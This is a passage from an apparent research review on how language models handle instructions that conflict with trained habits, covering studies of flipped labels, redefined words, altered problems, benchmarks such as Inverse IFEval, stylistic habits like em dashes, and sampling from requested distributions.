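When an instruction states the reversal explicitly, the model does not have to infer it. In *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) told models which word to output for each class and gave no examples. This mapping from classes to words is called a verbaliser. For a favourable review, natural verbalisers used "positive", neutral ones used unrelated words such as "foo" or "lake", and unnatural ones used "negative". The same instruction could therefore be easy or hard to follow, depending only on the words it assigned.

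The strongest models of the time, including GPT-4, did almost as well with neutral words as with natural ones, so they could apply an arbitrary mapping. With the true label names reversed, GPT-4's accuracy over nine datasets was close to chance. That figure is for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and is now of historical interest, but it shows that such averages can combine very different results. On film reviews, reversing the labels lowered GPT-4's accuracy by only 5 points, and it followed the instruction on nearly every review. On SICK, a dataset in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell by 99 points, to near zero. Guessing on a two-way task would give about 50% accuracy, so GPT-4 must have given the ordinary label on nearly every SICK item.

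Li and colleagues suggest that inference problems need more reasoning, which leaves the model less able to handle the reversal. Consistent with this, asking it to think step by step improved inference scores a lot and had little effect on sentiment. GPT-4 still scored 24.3 points lower than it did with natural labels. The explanation doesn't account for the results on one paraphrase dataset, where ChatGPT's accuracy dropped sharply and GPT-4's did not.

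#### Redefined nouns in translation

In ordinary use, people more often redefine one word in a longer text than a whole set of labels. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) redefined 150 familiar Mandarin nouns and had nine models translate sentences containing them into English. One prompt redefined *mǎnóng* ("programmer") as "apple". The sentence to translate could be about ripeness, which suits an apple, or employment, which suits a programmer.

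Across all conditions, 75% of the translations used the new meaning and 19% the familiar one. Models used the new meaning more often when the sentence supported it (86%) than when it supported the familiar one (64%). They also used it more for rare words (79%) than for common ones (71%), as we would expect if seeing a word more often in training makes its usual translation harder to displace. The differences between models were much larger. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model used the new meaning in 25% of its translations, and Google's Gemma 3 27B used it in 98%. In all four families that had a smaller and a larger version, the larger one used the new meaning more often.

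In one condition, the prompt instead told the model to rely on its knowledge of Mandarin and ignore any newly created rule, then stated the new definition. Seven of the nine models still used the new meaning in most translations, so the definition usually outweighed both the instruction and the prior. The wording may partly explain this, since the definition followed the instruction as a flat statement and a model could have read it as a fact about Mandarin. Changing "means" to "may mean" in every condition reduced use of the new meaning from 75% to 57%, which shows that the models were sensitive to how firmly the prompt stated the definition.

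Turning on reasoning made OpenAI's GPT-5.5 better at ignoring the definition when told to, but it pushed two of Alibaba's Qwen models towards almost always using the new meaning. A high rate of using the new meaning is therefore a doubtful measure of control. These prompts also contained the English word the model had to produce, as in the London example, so copying could explain some of the success.

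Models sometimes misread specialised vocabulary because the text never defines it. These errors are not failures to override the usual meaning, since a reader without the definition would have no reason to depart from it either. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash made errors on 44% of questions about redefined common words, compared with 15% for words in their usual sense.

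### Interference behind a correct answer

A model may give the requested word, but by a smaller margin than it would have without the competing association. Wang (2026) measured this effect in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* with a design based on the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Each item has a familiar word (for example, "doctor"), a new meaning for it (the target, "forest") and a word associated with its old meaning (the distractor, "hospital").

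The conflict prompt says that a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest" and then asks for a word related to "doctor", using only the glossary. The neutral prompt is the same except that a word with weak associations, such as "class", replaces "doctor" in both places. The target and distractor stay the same, so any general preference for "forest" or "hospital" affects both prompts. For each prompt, Wang computed the model's preference for the target in log odds,

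S = log P(target) − log P(distractor),

and defined interference as the amount of this preference that the familiar word takes away:

Δ = average S over the neutral prompts − S for the conflict prompt.

For the doctor item, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B averaged +16.64 nats on the neutral prompts and scored +8.03 on the conflict prompt, an interference of 8.61 nats. The model still favoured "forest" over "hospital" on the conflict prompt, but the odds fell from about 17 million to 1 to about 3,000 to 1.

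That item is extreme. Wang ran 176 items in four phrasings on 11 versions of open models. Average interference was positive in every model, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71 nats, which divides the odds by roughly 4 to 15. Arbitrary redefinitions, such as "doctor" as "forest", produced the most interference, 3.97 nats on average, while technical definitions, such as "thread" for a computing process, produced 2.54. Redefining a word as its opposite produced only 1.16, but those items also asked for a synonym instead of a related word, which may account for some of the difference.

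#### Prior strength, size and tuning

Wang measured the strength of each prior by asking for a word related to "doctor" with no redefinition and recording how strongly the model preferred "hospital" to "forest". Each additional nat of this preference was associated with 0.114 nats more interference, after controlling for word frequency, phrasing, model size and other factors. The slope was between 0.15 and 0.20 for three of the four kinds of item and indistinguishable from zero for the fourth, opposites.

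Given how small the slope is, the definition seems to suppress most of the old association in that context, leaving a remnant that is larger when the association is stronger. If the definition only added a fixed amount to the log odds and left the old association at full strength, we would expect a slope much nearer to 1. The slope would not be exactly 1 even then, because part of the preference for "hospital" comes from how common the two words are, which also affects the neutral prompts.

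In the same regression, larger models and instruction-tuned models had less interference. The averages for individual models are less uniform.

| Model | Base version (nats) | Instruction-tuned version (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.31 | 2.58 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.67 | 2.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.71 | 1.72 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.67 | 2.26 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.33 | 1.31 |

Tuning reduced interference in the three larger models and increased it in the two smaller ones. Among the base versions, the larger Qwen and Gemma models had more interference than the smaller ones. Neither size nor tuning reliably reduced interference, though the tuned version of the largest model had the least. Five pairs of models are a small sample, but they don't support the idea that instruction tuning always makes models rely more on familiar meanings, as it did in Flan-PaLM. Unlike the prompts in the Flan-PaLM experiment,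 Wang's prompts state the new meaning.

#### When hidden interference matters

If a test counted only how often the model preferred "forest" to "hospital", the doctor prompt would get a perfect score with or without interference. The lost margin matters when something else in the context also favours the old meaning. For example, a hypothetical later passage about nurses and wards that added 9 nats in favour of "hospital" would change the answer to the conflict prompt but not to the neutral prompt. Wang compared only the probabilities of two given words in short prompts, so the study doesn't show how often interference leads to errors in free writing.

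In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 14B to interpret the word "letter" as if it were "mouse", then had it complete a sentence such as "The cat chased the tiny gray". Over 870 word pairs, the redefinition raised the probability of the requested word ("letter" here) from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the usual word from 18% to 2%. When they inserted an ordinary sentence about a mouse eating crumbs between the redefinition and the question, "mouse" became the more likely completion again. The same sentence had very little effect without the redefinition. A sentence about a letter eating crumbs, which agrees with the redefinition, left the preference for "letter" almost unchanged.

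The instruction was loose enough to allow the reversal, so the reversal may not mean that the override is fragile. Saying that "letter" means mouse doesn't forbid calling a mouse a "mouse". After reading a sentence that uses the old word, a person might also complete the next one with "mouse". A glossary that excluded the old word would be a fairer test of whether a later sentence can break a definition.

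### Restoring the margin from inside

Wang also used activation patching to look for the internal states that carry the interference. In this method, researchers run a model on one prompt, save the vectors it computes at chosen words, and insert them into the same model while it processes another prompt. If the output changes to match the saved run, those vectors help explain why the two prompts produce different outputs. Wang copied vectors from the neutral prompt into the conflict prompt in five models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. Every item redefined a word as its opposite and had shown positive interference.

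Consider "small means big" followed by a request for a synonym of "small". Wang patched the word "small" in the definition, the word "big" in the definition, and "small" in the question. Recovery is the share of the lost margin that a patch brings back:

R = (M after patching − M in conflict) / (M in neutral − M in conflict),

where M is the target's logit minus the distractor's. Patching all three words gave an average recovery between 0.92 and 1.06, depending on the model, so it restored almost the whole margin. The best pair of words, always the two occurrences of "small", recovered between 0.59 and 0.89 at the same layer.

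Much of this recovery is unsurprising, because the prompts differ only at the two occurrences of "small", and replacing those vectors in an early layer is close to replacing the word itself. The vector at "big" is more interesting because that word is the same in both prompts. When Wang kept the other two patches but took the vector for "big" from a different item, recovery fell in all 142 cases tested. Average recovery was below zero in every model, meaning that the patched model favoured the requested answer less, on average, than it had with no patch.

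The mismatched patch failed because it suppressed the requested answer along with the familiar one. Both patches lowered the familiar answer's logit, the matching vector by 3 to 11 nats and the mismatched one by 5 to 14. But the mismatched vector also lowered the requested answer's logit by 8 to 17 nats, while the matching one lowered it by less than 2 in four of the five models and by about 7 in the fifth. An override therefore requires preserving support for the new meaning as well as suppressing the familiar one. An engineer who checked only whether the old answer's logit had fallen would have counted both patches as successes.

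This may be relevant to the attempts to remove the prior from Llama 3 8B by pushing against or deleting a single direction. Those attempts mostly lowered accuracy, but nobody has shown that the cause was the same. In Wang's swap, a vector from another item usually carries a different target word, so the experiment can't show whether the model needed the link between "small" and "big" or only the information that the word was "big". The experiment also covers only opposites, the one kind of item in which prior strength did not predict interference.

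### New rules for familiar tasks

A prompt can also change the rules of a whole task. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) uses hand-made variants of familiar tasks, such as arithmetic in base 9. In base 9, 27 + 35 is 63, because 7 and 5 make twelve, which is one nine and three, so we write 3 and carry 1. In base 10 the answer would be 62. Li and colleagues contrast these hand-made variants with their own method, which works with any classification task.

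A model that gets such sums wrong may be following its decimal habits, or it may have had too little practice with base 9. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, but the wrong answers can help. If the model keeps answering 62, it is probably adding in base 10. If it answers 54 or 71, it has made some other mistake in the calculation. Both problems can be present, since text contains a great deal of base 10 arithmetic and very little in base 9.

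In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the problem of practice by choosing a task that needs only counting. A model reads the commentary on a football shoot-out, with five shots for each team, and must name the winner. The rules vary. A team may score by missing the net, the lowest score may win, the prize may be ice cream instead of points, or the players may shoot a net into a ball. The researchers tested 14 models on 100 prompts for each set of rules, and grouped by price the models that had no special training for reasoning.

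| Models | Normal rules | Lowest score wins | Misses score | Misses score, net and ball swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap (5) | 98.8% | 99.2% | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| Expensive (7) | 93.7% | 91.0% | 84.6% | 83.1% |
| Reasoning (2) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra, made no mistakes under any of the rules. The others did worst when misses scored. Gemma 2 27B dropped from 81% under normal rules to 48%. These errors may come from the models' expectation that hitting the net is good, which Albright and colleagues designed the benchmark to detect.

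Comparing two of the rules weakens this explanation. Suppose each team takes five shots, and Team A hits the net four times and Team B twice. Team A wins under normal rules, but Team B wins if the lowest score wins (2 to 4) or if misses score (3 to 1). A model that fell back on the normal rules would therefore give the same wrong answer in both cases. Yet the cheap models had no trouble when the lowest score won. Their extra errors when misses scored may come from having to count misses, which is less familiar. GPT-4.1 mini showed the opposite pattern, with 78% accuracy when the lowest score won and 100% when misses scored, so no single explanation fits every model.

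Albright and colleagues also tried prompts with three solved examples. Unlike in the flipped-label studies, accuracy was lower with examples, averaging 81.8% instead of 94.6%. But accuracy fell by nearly as much under the normal rules, where there was no prior to override. The prompts with examples also posed harder questions, because the researchers had drawn both the examples and the new questions from the half of the original prompts that models found hardest.

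In a separate analysis, models were less certain of their wrong answers than of their right ones. Albright and colleagues say this doesn't establish a bias towards real-world expectations, since the errors could be due to chance. Counting how many wrong answers named the team that would have won under normal rules would provide better evidence. With solved examples, Gemma 2 27B was right only 7% of the time when misses scored, far below what guessing among the three possible answers would give, which suggests something more systematic than chance. But the same model was right only 37% of the time under normal rules with solved examples, so its difficulties went well beyond the changed rule.

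## Instructions that go against trained habits

A model needs only a few tokens to name a capital city or the winner of a shoot-out. In a long reply, a trained habit can return at every step, so even if the risk at each step is tiny, the overall risk grows with the length of the reply.

### A small risk at every token

Suppose a model complies with an instruction 99.9% of the time at each token, and slips are independent. The chance that a 1,000-token reply contains no slip is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so almost two in three such replies would break the instruction somewhere.

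| Compliance at each token | Margin over the habit (nats) | No slip in 100 tokens | No slip in 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.6 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 99% | 90% |
| 99.999% | 11.5 | 99.9% | 99% |

The 5-nat gap that made Paris an overwhelming favourite over London would be far too small to keep a trained habit out of a long reply. These figures are for sampling at temperature 1. Under greedy decoding, any positive margin is enough, but the model needs one at every step.

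The assumption of independence is doubtful. Once the model writes a bullet point, it stays in the context and makes another more likely, since lists usually have several items, so slips cluster. If a model averages one slip per 1,000 tokens but all the slips fall in one reply out of ten, with about ten slips in each of those, then 90% of replies are clean, compared with only 37% in the earlier example with the same average rate. Similarly, several paragraphs without a list can make a list less likely in the next one.

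A model told not to use bullet points can break that instruction only at the start of a line. If a 1,000-token reply has ten places where a list could start, and the model complies 90.5% of the time at each, the chance of a reply with no bullets is 37%. Averaging compliance over all tokens would make this model look nearly perfect, so a fair test has to count how many whole replies comply.

### Reversing the conventions of fine-tuning

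The complaint about forbidden bullet points comes from *Inverse IFEval*, a benchmark of 1,012 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. To build it, researchers at ByteDance and three Chinese universities listed the conventions followed in the example answers that developers use for fine-tuning, then wrote instructions that reverse them. Experts wrote the first prompts, language models generated many more from them, and experts reviewed the results.

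Other language models marked the answers. The first judge was right 88% of the time on a set of answers that human experts had already scored. The researchers then chose a separate judge for each type of instruction and gave it more detailed guidance, which raised accuracy to 98%.

The table gives English scores, in per cent, for the eight types of instruction. Both Qwen columns are for versions of Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, one of which reasons at length before answering.

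| What the prompt requires | o3 | GPT-5 | Qwen3, reasoning | Qwen3, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code without comments | 83 | 84 | 80 | 85 |
| Advice without lists or paragraph breaks | 68 | 73 | 58 | 22 |
| A set number of typing errors | 88 | 84 | 57 | 36 |
| A set number of wrong answers to easy questions | 79 | 75 | 58 | 22 |
| An answer based on a passage with a false claim | 82 | 77 | 69 | 52 |
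| Obeying only the last of several changed instructions | 85 | 78 | 65 | 59 |
| A trivial question phrased like a standard problem | 71 | 65 | 40 | 47 |
| Noticing that no offered option is correct | 57 | 60 | 6 | 35 |
| Overall | 76 | 74 | 54 | 40 |

OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall score of the 22 models in both languages. The models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how newer models would do, and the differences between types of instruction are more useful.

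Models that do well on ordinary instructions can do badly on instructions that go against trained habits. IFEval, a 2023 benchmark, tests requirements that a program can check, such as answer length. The non-reasoning Qwen3 ranked 5th on IFEval and 15th on *Inverse IFEval*, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked near the top on both.

The researchers attribute the low scores to "cognitive inertia" from fine-tuning and note that Qwen's non-reasoning models did especially badly. But Qwen's reasoning models were also fine-tuned, and the benchmark included no base models, which would be hard to test because they often fail to follow instructions of any kind. The scores therefore show that these instructions are difficult, but not how much of the difficulty comes from habits learned in post-training.

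Some of the errors have other causes. When asked to answer in three sentences with one, two and three typing errors respectively, Claude 4 Opus put four errors in the last sentence and none in the other two. It could write misspelled words, so the trouble may have been counting. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was asked for at least 23 high-protein foods without bullet points, and it produced a numbered list. The judges counted this as a failure, though a user could reasonably disagree. ByteDance's Doubao failed much more clearly when it was told to get only one of five easy questions right and answered all five correctly.

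When asked to give wrong answers deliberately, the reasoning version of Qwen3 scored 58% in English and 95% in Chinese, even though the two sets are translations of each other. If the tendency to answer correctly had a fixed strength, we would expect the scores to be much closer.

The researchers also let five models try each prompt up to 32 times and kept the best attempt. Four of them then scored around 90% or higher, which the researchers take as a sign that the models are able to do the tasks. Passing this test requires little control, because a model that complies on only 7% of its attempts has a 90% chance of complying at least once in 32. The extra attempts also don't help a user who wants one answer.

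### Giving a wrong answer on purpose

Answering correctly is the broadest habit models learn in post-training, because nearly every kind of training task rewards it. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) tested how well models can depart from this habit when the request is simple. They gave each model the same item twice, once with the normal instruction to answer correctly and once with an unusual one. Depending on the task, the unusual instruction was to choose a wrong multiple-choice option, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the answer to an arithmetic problem.

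A model that doesn't know the right answer cannot show whether it would have withheld it. The researchers therefore defined an instruction-following failure rate, or IFFR, that counts only the items a model gets right under the normal instruction:

IFFR = P(correct under the unusual instruction | correct under the normal instruction).

If a model normally answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and still answers 720 of those 800 correctly when told to answer wrongly, its failure rate is 90%.

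The tests covered five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, all with reasoning turned off and with greedy decoding. The table gives failure rates for five of the nine datasets, averaged over three wordings of each instruction.

| Parameters | Reading comprehension | School science | Film reviews | Financial news | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7% | 79.8% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 60.7% |
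| 2 billion | 98.0% | 92.1% | 84.1% | 94.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 80.7% | 36.1% | 36.8% | 32.5% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 25.1% | 20.1% | 49.9% | 57.3% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 4.2% | 0.5% | 8.6% | 2.4% | 17.7% |

The smallest model gave film reviews their true label 82% of the time under the normal instruction and 83% of the time when told to give the opposite label. It evidently had the skill, but the instruction had almost no effect. The largest model complied nearly every time outside arithmetic. Refusals can't explain the failures on the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, because the researchers compared only the logits of the permitted answers.

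Larger models had mostly done worse on the memo trap, but most of the models tested on it were base models, while all the Qwen3.5 models had been post-trained. Size may strengthen the prior while post-training makes larger models better at following instructions.

The 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate depended heavily on how the instruction was worded, which the averages don't show. On financial news, the standard deviation across the three phrasings was 47 points, so at least one phrasing must have worked nearly every time and another must have failed on most items. A user who tried only one phrasing could conclude either that the model reliably follows the instruction or that it usually fails.

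The arithmetic column is less reliable than the others. The 2-billion-parameter model solved fewer than 6% of the 180 problems normally, so its failure rate is based on about 11 problems. The measure also counts any number other than the original answer as a success, so a model could get a perfect score by tripling every answer. Small models may have low failure rates here only because the longer instruction made them miscalculate. The rise in failures at the largest size has better support, since that model solved 97% of the problems normally and gave the undoubled answer to nearly a fifth of those. Farajidizaji and Raina do not explain why it did worse than the next smaller model.

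### Familiar problems with changed conditions

A model can also follow a habit while working towards the answer. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered well-known problems so that the usual method no longer gave the right result. A language model proposed five unusual conditions for each of 220 hard mathematics problems, 90 of them from AIME, an American competition. Another model filtered the 1,100 variants for validity, and a person with mathematical training checked those that passed, leaving 84. The researchers added 80 puzzles whose altered premises made them trivial.

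One puzzle alters the Fibonacci rabbit problem, in which the number of rabbit pairs follows the Fibonacci sequence from month to month. In the altered version, the first pair is permanently infertile, so there are never more than two rabbits. A reasoning model rejected this reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary and calculated the usual growth.

To separate this kind of error from misreading, Jang and colleagues had a language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each solution and judge whether the solver had recognized the altered conditions. They then measured accuracy only on the solutions that passed. Like the IFFR, this measure excludes cases where the model lacked something it needed to comply, though it relies on one model's judgement of another's written reasoning.

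| Model | AIME variants, no reasoning | AIME variants, reasoning | Puzzles, no reasoning | Puzzles, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 45% | 33% | 74% | 38% |
| Qwen3 235B | 46% | 24% | 74% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 55% | 49% | 66% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 50% | 70% | 69% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 57% | 80% | 66% |

Reasoning lowered accuracy in every pair, but only the Qwen models had a large drop on both kinds of problem. Several of the other differences are within the published margins of error, which are about 7 points for the AIME variants, of which there were only 34. On altered problems from another mathematics set, OpenAI's o3-mini did somewhat better than the non-reasoning models in the comparison. The evidence that reasoning models are generally stubborn is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests.

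The solutions went wrong in three recurring ways. Some models kept reinterpreting a plain condition until it fitted the familiar problem. Others used only part of the instructions, usually the last or most prominent part. Others assumed that the user had made a typing or translation error, as when a model explained away the sentence "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem". Assuming an error is often sensible with real users, but a typing error is unlikely to explain that sentence.

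Jang and colleagues also compared each paragraph of reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems. Accuracy hardly changed until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, and then it fell sharply. In the reasoning models' wrong answers, the share of such paragraphs grew as the reasoning went on. We would expect this if earlier steps serve as context for later ones, so that one familiar step makes the next more likely. But a paragraph may resemble the original solution because the two problems share most of their text, so the measure is rough.

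#### Less reasoning, or a better prompt

Cutting Qwen3 32B off after 2,000 tokens of reasoning raised its accuracy on the AIME variants from 33% to 54%. But it lowered accuracy on the original AIME problems from 75% to 31%, so a user would have to know which problems were unusual before deciding when to use the cutoff.

The researchers then tried adding a statement that the problem contained no typing errors and that the model had to follow the instructions. They conclude that the rigid behaviour persisted, but the best of their three wordings raised accuracy by 12 points on both sets of altered mathematics problems, to 45% and 47%, without lowering it on the originals.

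#### Why reasoning helps on one benchmark and hurts on the other

Reasoning improved overall scores on *Inverse IFEval* but lowered them in the study with the infertile rabbits problem, and both studies include Qwen3 models. The prompts differ in how explicit the unusual requirement is. "Do not use lists" is a direct instruction, so a model that reasons can restate it and check its draft against it. The rabbits' infertility is one condition in a problem that otherwise looks standard, and longer reasoning gives the model more chances to return to the standard solution.

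This explanation is plausible, but the results for individual types of instruction only partly support it. Some items had no correct option and no instruction telling the model to reject them all. On these, the reasoning version of Qwen3 scored 6% in English, against 35% for the version without reasoning. Reasoning also lowered scores in Chinese and in a pair of smaller Qwen3 models. In one such item, Claude 4 Opus calculated that a cup weighed 75 grams, noted that this was not an option, and chose 45. On trivial questions phrased like standard problems, which resemble the altered puzzles more closely, reasoning lowered the larger Qwen3's score in English but raised it in Chinese.

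### Habits that a conversation creates

An instruction may also have to overcome a pattern in the context. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, wrote conversations in which the user asks for one behaviour, such as always giving a certain token, answering in a particular language or adopting a persona. The earlier replies, which the researchers also wrote, consistently do something else. The model then has to either follow the instruction or continue the pattern in what look like its own past replies.

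This design separates the effects of training from those of context, because the researchers control how many contrary replies the model sees. When it sees none, only training can work against the instruction. If a model complies at first but stops as contrary replies accumulate, the context must be responsible. A user can run a simple version of this test by starting a new conversation, where only habits from training will remain.

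*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* reports results for 13 models and 16 instructions in conversations of up to 50 turns. Models' average compliance ranged from 1% to 99%, and their scores on standard capability tests predicted it poorly. Goworek and Dubossarsky, who cite the study, write that after repeated examples that contradict the instruction, models shift from following the instruction to following the pattern.

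Following the examples made a model succeed in the flipped-label experiments, but here it makes the model fail. High sensitivity to patterns in the context will therefore help with one kind of override and hinder another, unless the model also gives explicit instructions priority. This could be why general capability predicts so little, but the averages alone can't confirm it.

Trained habits can also combine with habits induced by the context. If training causes a chat model to slip back into bullet points once in a long conversation, that reply becomes an example in the context and makes bullet points even more likely in the next turn.

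### Goblins in ChatGPT

Experiments with written prompts rarely reveal where a habit came from, but in one case the developer traced the cause and published it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models had begun often using goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. Mentions of the creatures increased again with GPT-5.4.

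At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including one called Nerdy. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Nerdy's system prompt, the text a developer places before each conversation, asked for playful language but did not mention goblins.

The cause was a reward signal used during reinforcement learning to score how well outputs fitted the Nerdy personality. This had the unintended effect of favoring creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same tasks without those words.

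OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions of the creatures increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI describes a loop in which some rewarded outputs mention the creatures, developers reuse model outputs as fine-tuning examples, and the next round of training makes the mentions more common. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many such examples, and other creatures that appeared often included raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

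GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins and gremlins less often after OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026. The withdrawal removed a prompt that had encouraged the habit, without retraining the model. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy option in ChatGPT, but it still mentioned these creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy responses from the comparison. By then the preference was part of GPT-5.5's ordinary output distribution.

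For future training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, instead. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction, which banned mentions of goblins and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". This ban is easier to obey than the one on the word "Paris", because a model can usually leave out a metaphor without finding a replacement.

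The instruction did not remove the habit from the model, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction for users who want the creatures back. Retraining addresses the cause, but OpenAI gave no figures for a model trained after the fix or for how much the instruction reduced mentions of the creatures. The case is therefore much better evidence about how a habit arises than about which remedy works.

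### Em dashes and "not X but Y"

Em dashes are harder for a model to suppress than mentions of goblins, because it could use one in almost every sentence. In November 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that ChatGPT would now leave out em dashes if a user's custom instructions, which are saved text added to each conversation, told it to. Many users had already tried such an instruction without success, so the improvement probably came from a change OpenAI made to the model or to the way ChatGPT handles saved instructions. Altman gave no figures. He also announced no change to the default, so users who didn't give the instruction would still get em dashes. If OpenAI made the improvement through training, then it depended on both the retraining and the instruction.

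Another familiar mark of chatbot prose is denying one thing to assert something grander, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey." *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) notes that readers outside research list such contrasts among the features of machine writing that annoy them. Because the construction is legitimate, counting its uses is only a first step. *Not X, but When* (2026) examines whether the Mandarin version suits its context.

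Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, compared how often people and three sizes of Anthropic's Claude use epanorthosis in different genres. In English speeches, the models used it 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 for human speakers. In informal answers to questions, the models used it 1.3 times per 10,000 words, compared with 8.2 for people. Neither difference would remain significant after a correction for the number of genres tested, and the human speeches were mostly old ones by American presidents and similar speakers. Still, the data give some reason to think that the models use epanorthosis in the wrong genres as well as too often.

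Boggia suspects that preference training is the main cause, because human raters tend to favour confident phrasing. The experiments do not test this, since they never compare a base model with its post-trained version.

They test several remedies, all in Italian. One gives Claude a one-line instruction to write affirmatively and avoid the construction. Another, "best of six", generates six drafts and keeps the one with the fewest instances. Rewriting asks for a second version without the construction. The last two remedies train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, on top of a fixed model.

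| Remedy | Instances per 10,000 words before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction, speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 |
| One-line instruction, argumentative essays | 56.9 | 17.2 |
| One-line instruction, promotional text | 32.3 | 16.8 |
| Best of six drafts | 59.9 | 20.9 |
| Rewriting the draft | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| Adapter trained on preferences between pairs | 60.3 | 68.9 |
| Adapter trained on plain examples | 75.4 | 1.7 |

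The rows come from small experiments with different prompts and models, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. The reduction in promotional text could easily be due to chance, but a single sentence had a large effect on speeches and essays. Boggia warns elsewhere in the paper that instructions do not reliably override a trained disposition, though these results are rather more encouraging.

The averages after the instruction are close to the human rates in Italian, which are about 14 for speeches and 12 for essays. Boggia counts this as success because the aim is to match human writers in each genre. But the two larger Claude models, Sonnet and Opus, stopped using the figure altogether, as the ban required, while the smallest, Haiku, used it about half as often as before. The averages are near the human rates only because they combine two models that fell below those rates with one that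 stayed above them.

The counts are somewhat uncertain because a program searched for particular phrasings. The instruction named several of them, so a model could lower its score by expressing the same contrast another way. In an Italian sample checked by hand, the program found only about half of the instances.

Training also gave mixed results. The adapter trained on preferences learned to rank plain sentences above emphatic ones in its training pairs, but the model kept writing emphatic ones. Training on plain examples nearly eliminated the rhetorical figure from the output of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. Nobody tested that adapter on a large commercial model, and Boggia checked only informally that the meaning of the text stayed the same.

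An adapter can also run at partial strength, so users can adjust the habit without writing a new prompt. At three-quarters strength, the rate in essays was 12.3, almost exactly the human rate, but in speeches it was already zero. At one-quarter strength, the rate in promotional text rose from 68.5 to 96.0 before falling at higher settings. That rise may be noise, since there were only two prompts per genre. Even so, a user who wanted a human rate everywhere would have to find a separate setting for each kind of text.

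## Requests for a spread of answers

A model can match the rate at which people use a rhetorical figure only across many sentences, not in a single one. Some users ask for frequencies directly. A researcher who uses a model in place of survey respondents may want 70% of the replies to agree with a statement, and a program that plays a game against people needs moves they can't predict.

The decoding method supplies the randomness, so the model does not have to. If the model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, sampling at temperature 1 will return A in about 70% of calls. The instruction only has to set the log odds correctly, as in the earlier biased-coin example.

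### Measuring the error

The usual measure of how far a model's proportions are from the requested ones is total variation distance, which adds up the differences between two distributions and halves the sum:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, with the sum running over every possible answer x.

Suppose the target is 70% A and 30% B, and a model gives A 90% of the time and B 10%. Each share is off by 0.2, so the distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. A model that always gives A has a distance of 0.3, and one that always gives B has a distance of 0.7. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they have no answer in common.

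The score for the same fault depends on the target. A model that always gives one answer scores 0.3 when the target is 70/30 but 0.8 when the target is five equally likely answers. Even a perfect sampler scores about 0.03 on average, rather than 0, over 200 draws from a 70/30 distribution because of chance variation.

### Seventy-thirty

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a series of target distributions and called it 200 times for each at temperature 1.

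| Target | Share of the most frequent answer | Error (TV) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 100% | 0.00 |
| A 70%, B 30% | 100% | 0.30 |
| Three options: 50%, 30%, 20% | 98% | 0.48 |
| 1 or 5 equally often, never 2, 3 or 4 | 100% | 0.50 |
| Five options: 40%, 30%, 15%, 10%, 5% | 100% | 0.60 |
| 1 to 5 equally often | 94% | 0.74 |

When asked to split its answers evenly between 1 and 5, GPT-4o followed only the part of the instruction that a single answer can satisfy. It never gave 2, 3 or 4, but it also never gave 5.

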